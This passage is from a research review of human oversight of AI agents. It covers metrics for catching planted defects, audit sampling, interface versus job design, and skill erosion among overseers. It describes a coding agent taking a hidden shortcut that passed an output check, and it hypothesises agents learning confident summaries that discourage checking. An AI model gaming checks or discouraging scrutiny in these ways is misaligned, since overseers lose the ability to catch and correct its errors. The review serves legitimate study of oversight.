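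| Kind of oversight | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 | Confidence of 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 misses (79%) |
| Behavioural | Inspecting code, running tests, questioning the agent | Some check beyond the required one in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Whether the participant found and fixed the defect | 28 of 71 (39%) |

Counting tests or clicks would have made most participants look careful, but much of their activity could not have revealed the defect. In 25 of the 65 tasks with extra checks, they did nothing aimed at the task's particular risks. Many just reran the supplied example or told the agent to "check" its work. In the other 40, they tested something relevant, which exposed the defect in 35. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted check.

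Participants' confidence barely differed between defects they resolved in the first round, where it averaged 4.30, and those they missed, where it averaged 4.12. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise found that confidence could rise without a meaningful gain in accuracy. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

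Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

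Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing. Neither gave a reliable sign of good oversight. Across the whole group, people's gaze settled on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect, but among the 16 who caught one and missed one, the pattern reversed. The watch data did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones, or flawed code from correct code.

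A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, with detection rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they treat it as suggestive.

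Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They may have learned to expect hidden defects, in which case 28% is closer to the rate in everyday work. The tasks were also short and the researchers chose the defects, so 39% is not a general detection rate for people who oversee coding agents. The study's measure of effective oversight covers only planted defects, not damage from needless changes to correct code.

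### Measuring the intervention itself

Detecting an error helps little if the operator then takes too long to act or stops the wrong thing. Researchers who study automated driving measure how quickly and how well drivers take over. Studies of AI agents should likewise record when the error began, when the operator noticed it, when she acted and when the system reached a safe state.

Suppose a faulty rule makes the refund agent send £80 to the wrong customer every two minutes, starting at 10:00. The overseer notices at 10:20 and pauses the agent at 10:24, but scheduled payments keep going out until she cancels them at 10:30. She took 20 minutes to detect the error and another ten to reach a safe state. A better warning could shorten the first period, and a stop control that also cancels scheduled payments could shorten the second.

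To calculate the harm avoided, researchers need to know what would have happened without the overseer. In a simulator, they can run the same scenario with nobody watching. If the error had continued until a routine check at 17:00, the agent would have paid out £16,800. With the overseer, it paid out £1,200, so she prevented £15,600 of harm. If the pause also delayed 40 valid refunds at a cost of £2 each, the net benefit is £15,520. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also lists irreversible effects and their cost as useful measurements. For the shop, that cost is the part of the £1,200 that customers do not return.

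Average detection times can mislead because they leave out people who never notice. If three of ten overseers catch an error with one screen, in two minutes on average, and nine of ten catch it with another, in eight minutes on average, the first screen looks faster even though most people using it missed the error. A better measure is the share of overseers who brought the system to a safe state before the deadline. A study should also include sessions in which nothing goes wrong, to measure how often overseers intervene needlessly.

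### A measurement plan for the refund screen

Before release, the shop's supplier could compare the old and new screens in a simulator, using planted failures and valid claims that look odd. It should choose the main measure in advance so that it cannot later pick whichever one improved.

| Purpose | Measurement | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Share of wrong payments stopped before five o'clock, and share of valid payments stopped | Compare decisions with the known answers, and calculate *d*′ and *c* |
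| Speed | Time from error to detection, and from detection to a safe state | Timestamps from the simulated agent and payment service |
| Net benefit | Harm avoided, minus the cost of needless stops | Run each scenario again without an overseer |
| Reason for misses | Whether she looked at evidence that could reveal the error | Screen recordings and an interview |
| Awareness | Answers at each of the three levels | Two or three SAGAT freezes, in separate sessions |
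| Burden | NASA-TLX, and thoroughness compared with her own average | Questionnaires after each session |

The freezes belong in separate sessions because asking about double payments would prompt the overseer to look for them. The supplier could leave out eye tracking and heart-rate monitors, which are expensive and have shown little value for this purpose. It might still use the SUS to find out whether people dislike the screen, but should not count a good score as evidence of safety.

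*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Measurement therefore has to continue after release. For each payment, the log should record what the agent proposed, which version of the model it used, what the screen showed, what the overseer opened, what she decided and when, and what finally happened to the money.

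A missed error looks like any other approval in the log, so a second person has to check a random sample of approvals to estimate how many errors the overseer missed. Suppose that in one month the overseer stops 160 payments, of which 60 were wrong, and approves 10,000. A colleague rechecks 300 of the approved payments and finds three wrong ones. This suggests that about 100 wrong payments got through, so the overseer caught 60 of about 160 wrong payments, or about 38%. She also stopped 100 of about 10,000 valid payments, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Together, the two rates give a *d*′ of about 2.0.

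The estimate is rough because it rests on three errors in a sample of 300. The true number missed could be from about 20 to 290, and the detection rate from 17% to 74%. If the colleague rechecked 3,000 payments and found 30 wrong, the range for the detection rate would narrow to between 30% and 47%. The shop could reduce this work by combining samples from several months, or by sampling large and unusual payments more heavily and correcting for that in the calculation.

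Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over days or weeks and change the system itself. The audit figures are useful for systemic oversight. The shop should calculate them separately for each version of the model, because an average over the whole year could hide a sharp fall after an update. If the detection rate falls, the recorded screens and decisions can show whether the overseer had the evidence in front of her. If she did not, the designer has to change the screen. If she did but had only a few seconds per payment, the shop has to give her fewer cases.

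## How far can interface design make human oversight effective?

If the refund overseer misses errors, the shop could improve her screen, have software do more of the checking, or change her job. Researchers and developers disagree about which of these matters most.

| View | Why oversight fails | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Interface view | Screens hide what matters and make it hard to step in | Better displays, warnings and controls |
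| Automation view | People cannot reliably check fast systems that are mostly right | Software does most of the checking, and people keep a few decisions |
| Job view | Overseers lack authority, time, skill or feedback | Change the job and the organisation around it |

### Better interfaces

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks before consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any point. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think tools alone are not enough. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they describe the opposing view, that better explanations, reasoning traces and audit logs will give users what they need.

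Interface design affects how many errors people catch. In the puzzle experiment, people accepted fewer wrong moves when they saw a precise description of each piece. But Microsoft's improved trace display did not help people catch more errors, and programmers who could read and run all of an agent's code still left most of its silent defects unfixed. Overseers therefore need to look for the right thing as well as have access to the evidence.

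### Leaving most checks to software

The most direct evidence for the automation view is Anthropic's experiment, in which human testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while a classifier blocked most of them. Older evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

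The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
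| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, people who oversee a system that is better at the task than they are may struggle to tell when to trust it.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's update, covers generative AI, mostly in newer studies, and used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), a comparison that only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned parts in advance, too few to show an effect. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the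 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These patterns do not establish causes, and the researchers' own checks of the automated analysis were small.

Neither meta-analysis tested oversight directly. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and the experiments measured average performance. Overseers who slightly lower average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent the few most harmful errors. The findings support giving overseers the decisions they can make better than the software, such as whether a loyal customer deserves an exception, instead of asking them to re-judge every refund.

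### What the overseer's job must provide

According to a framework by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues summarise, an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over her own attention and conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. An interface can help with all four, but a button for holding payments is of little use to an overseer whose manager penalises her for delaying them.

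Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, show how much knowledge oversight can require. They observed a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

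This case poses a problem for both the interface and automation views. An interface that showed every step would not help an overseer who didn't know why the differences between flies mattered. A programmer could add an automated check for this shortcut, but only after a scientist had recognised it as a mistake.

The laboratory also had a display that worked well because an expert knew what to look for. To check an analysis of walking, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so he could quickly see if the agent had used the wrong data. But the plot can still look plausible when the agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen if it overlooks that some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others 1.

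The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. When the instructions were short, the agent had to fill in the method itself and sometimes got it wrong. With detailed instructions, the team risked doing the agent's scientific work for it, and in one small trial the agent was also more expensive to run.

Passi and Singh conclude that builders and deployers must share responsibility for oversight. Builders should let users click part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers should secure access to incident records, decide who may halt an agent or demand a rerun, and give those people time and training. Otherwise overseers become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

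The cases come from one laboratory's tests, so they show how errors can escape notice but not how often they do. Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and the interview study of 17 developers, so the three works are not independent evidence for the job view.

### Three months with a learning assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course whose 159 students discussed their weekly exercises with an AI assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors could skip most of the 2,493 interactions. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

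They assessed the work using the same psychological model as in the earlier grading workshops, which covers whether work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, leaves them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. At the first workshop, the tutors were content with their freedom and found the workload manageable. But they described the task as boring and tedious, several felt cut off from the students, and seven of the eight were unsure whether their comments had any effect. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

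In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for instance by length | Seven tutors valued the control, but the work still felt repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and comment for the others to see | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their reviews | Feedback was welcome but too infrequent |
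| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Tutors said little about it, but one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors send a student a message | Some used it to correct problems directly, but students could not reply |
| Change in the assistant's behaviour | Turned the tutors' comments into new instructions for shorter explanations and less revealing hints | It showed that comments could have an effect, but it happened only once |

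Ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Ratings of connection with others stayed the same or fell for seven, even though the tutors praised the peer-sharing feature. The researchers suggest that the feature made tutors notice how isolated their work still was.

At the second workshop, all eight tutors still raised concerns about whether their comments made a difference. The lecturer had wanted to check the comments' quality before they affected what students saw, so the assistant changed only once in three months. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left the tutors with almost no influence. A better screen could have shown them what happened to each comment, but it would usually have shown that nothing had changed yet.

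The tutors also lacked a shared standard for good behaviour. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues call this a normative gap. An interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but somebody with authority has to decide what the assistant should do. The refund shop has the same problem if nobody has decided how generous to be with late claims.

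This study is the best evidence here for the job view, because the researchers improved the interface and could see which complaints remained. But the tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, near the end of term, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also did not measure whether the tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes. The study supports the claim that some sources of dissatisfaction lie outside the interface, but not the claim that people catch more errors when their job is more satisfying.

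### Whether oversight erodes skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice at finding evidence, doubting conclusions and spotting anything unusual, so they become worse at checking that work. This extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators to office work. They also describe a feedback loop, which is plausible but still a hypothesis. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

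Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show why even a careful organisation might let skill decline. People and an automated checker each provide evidence about whether work contains an error. If their evidence is independent, the squares of their sensitivities add up:

*d*′² (together) = *d*′² (people) + *d*′² (checker)

The organisation decides how much practice to pay for. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model gives these results:

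| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Strong | 99.3% | 21.5% |

If the organisation with the strong checker kept its staff as skilled as the staff who use the weak one, it would catch about 99.9% of errors instead of 99.3% while the checker worked, which hardly justifies the practice. Once the checker failed, the organisation would catch 75.0% instead of 21.5%.

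These figures are simulated, and they also give a reason to automate. Averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. Whether the loss of skill matters therefore depends on how much harm an outage could do and whether the organisation can stop work until the checker is back.

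Training that begins after the checker fails may come too late. If staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, they must start with about 1.37 times the required capability (1/0.9³). An easier precaution is to hold more doubtful cases during an outage. In the model, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% raises the least practised staff's initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

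Evidence of skill loss is limited. The best-known study comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per examination, did not fall significantly.

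Controlled experiments show that using AI can weaken people's unaided performance in the short term. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning. Those who had used it did worse on the remaining problems and gave up more readily. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI helped people judge news stories at the time but did not build a lasting ability to do so alone. Their unaided performance declined for fake stories and held steady for real ones, a pattern that would be worrying in an overseer, whose job is to find problems. Neither experiment followed experts to see whether they lost skills they already had.

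### Practice and forming a judgement first

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose six groups of remedies, some for developers and others for employers:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records her own decision before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent presents related actions together for review |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer checks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same |
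| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody approves work from which they benefit |

They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike interfaces that make them think harder.

The evidence for regular practice comes mainly from aviation. In one study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. Other research found that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This suggests that overseers need to practise diagnosing problems as well as using the controls. The studies are observational, so better pilots may simply have flown more.

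Some regulators already require practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. Employers would also have to record the practice. The US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying in 2013, but an official audit three years later found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually.

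Some evidence supports asking people to form a judgement before consulting the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and later without it. Their skill development depended more on how much they had kept reasoning independently than on how often they had asked for help. The study suggests that interfaces could encourage a first attempt or give only partial hints. However, people who reason more may learn faster anyway, and the study covered only short-term learning.

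In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people who received no recommendation chose correctly less often. The refund shop could limit such errors by asking the overseer to decide first on only a small random sample of cases and showing her the agent's recommendation from the start on the rest. This would give her regular practice and measure her unaided skill, but nobody has shown that it would preserve her ability to intervene months later.

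### Where the views part

The deepest disagreement is over whether an overseer can judge a system independently while relying on the system's account of its own work. Some tutors valued what they learned from the assistant's conversations. Faas and colleagues warn that learning this way can make an overseer's judgement depend on the system she is supposed to assess. If she learns the shop's refund policy from the agent's explanations, she may also adopt the agent's misreading of it.

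Researchers could use Gan and Gan's formula to test whether people add anything to the checker. They would give the same cases to people alone, to the checker alone and to both together. Suppose people have a sensitivity of 1.65 and the checker 2.5. If their evidence is independent and people use it well, the combination should reach about 3.0 and catch 91% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. If it reaches only 2.5, it will catch about 80%, and the people have added nothing. They could be missing the same errors as the checker or deferring to it. To find out which, researchers could randomly assign some people to record their own decision before seeing the checker's. If the shortfall disappears in that group, deference was the cause, and a change to the interface can fix it.

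A second dispute is whether automated checking erodes expertise. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing everyone without it, using planted errors. Separately randomizing extra training would show whether practice prevents any decline. The study would have to be large, because a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases measures *d*′² with a standard error of about 0.8, while one period's loss in their example is only 0.37. Even a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 73 teams for an 80% chance of detecting that loss, if every team declined equally.

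An employer could separate the effects of the screen and the job by randomly assigning overseers to an old or a new screen, and to their existing job or one with more time, clear authority and prompt feedback on the results of their interventions. After several months, researchers would compare how many planted errors each of the four groups had stopped and how many sound actions they had blocked. If the new screen helped equally in both jobs, that would support the interface view. If it helped only in the improved job, that would show that the screen alone is not enough, as the job view holds.

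Testing whether software can replace human reviewers would require a trial that compares software alone, people reviewing everything, and software that leaves a few selected decisions to people. The trial should measure harm, and it should include periods when the checking software is down and failures that its developers did not foresee. If people prevented no additional harm even under those conditions, there would be little reason to keep them as general reviewers, though they would still have to decide what they wanted the system to do.
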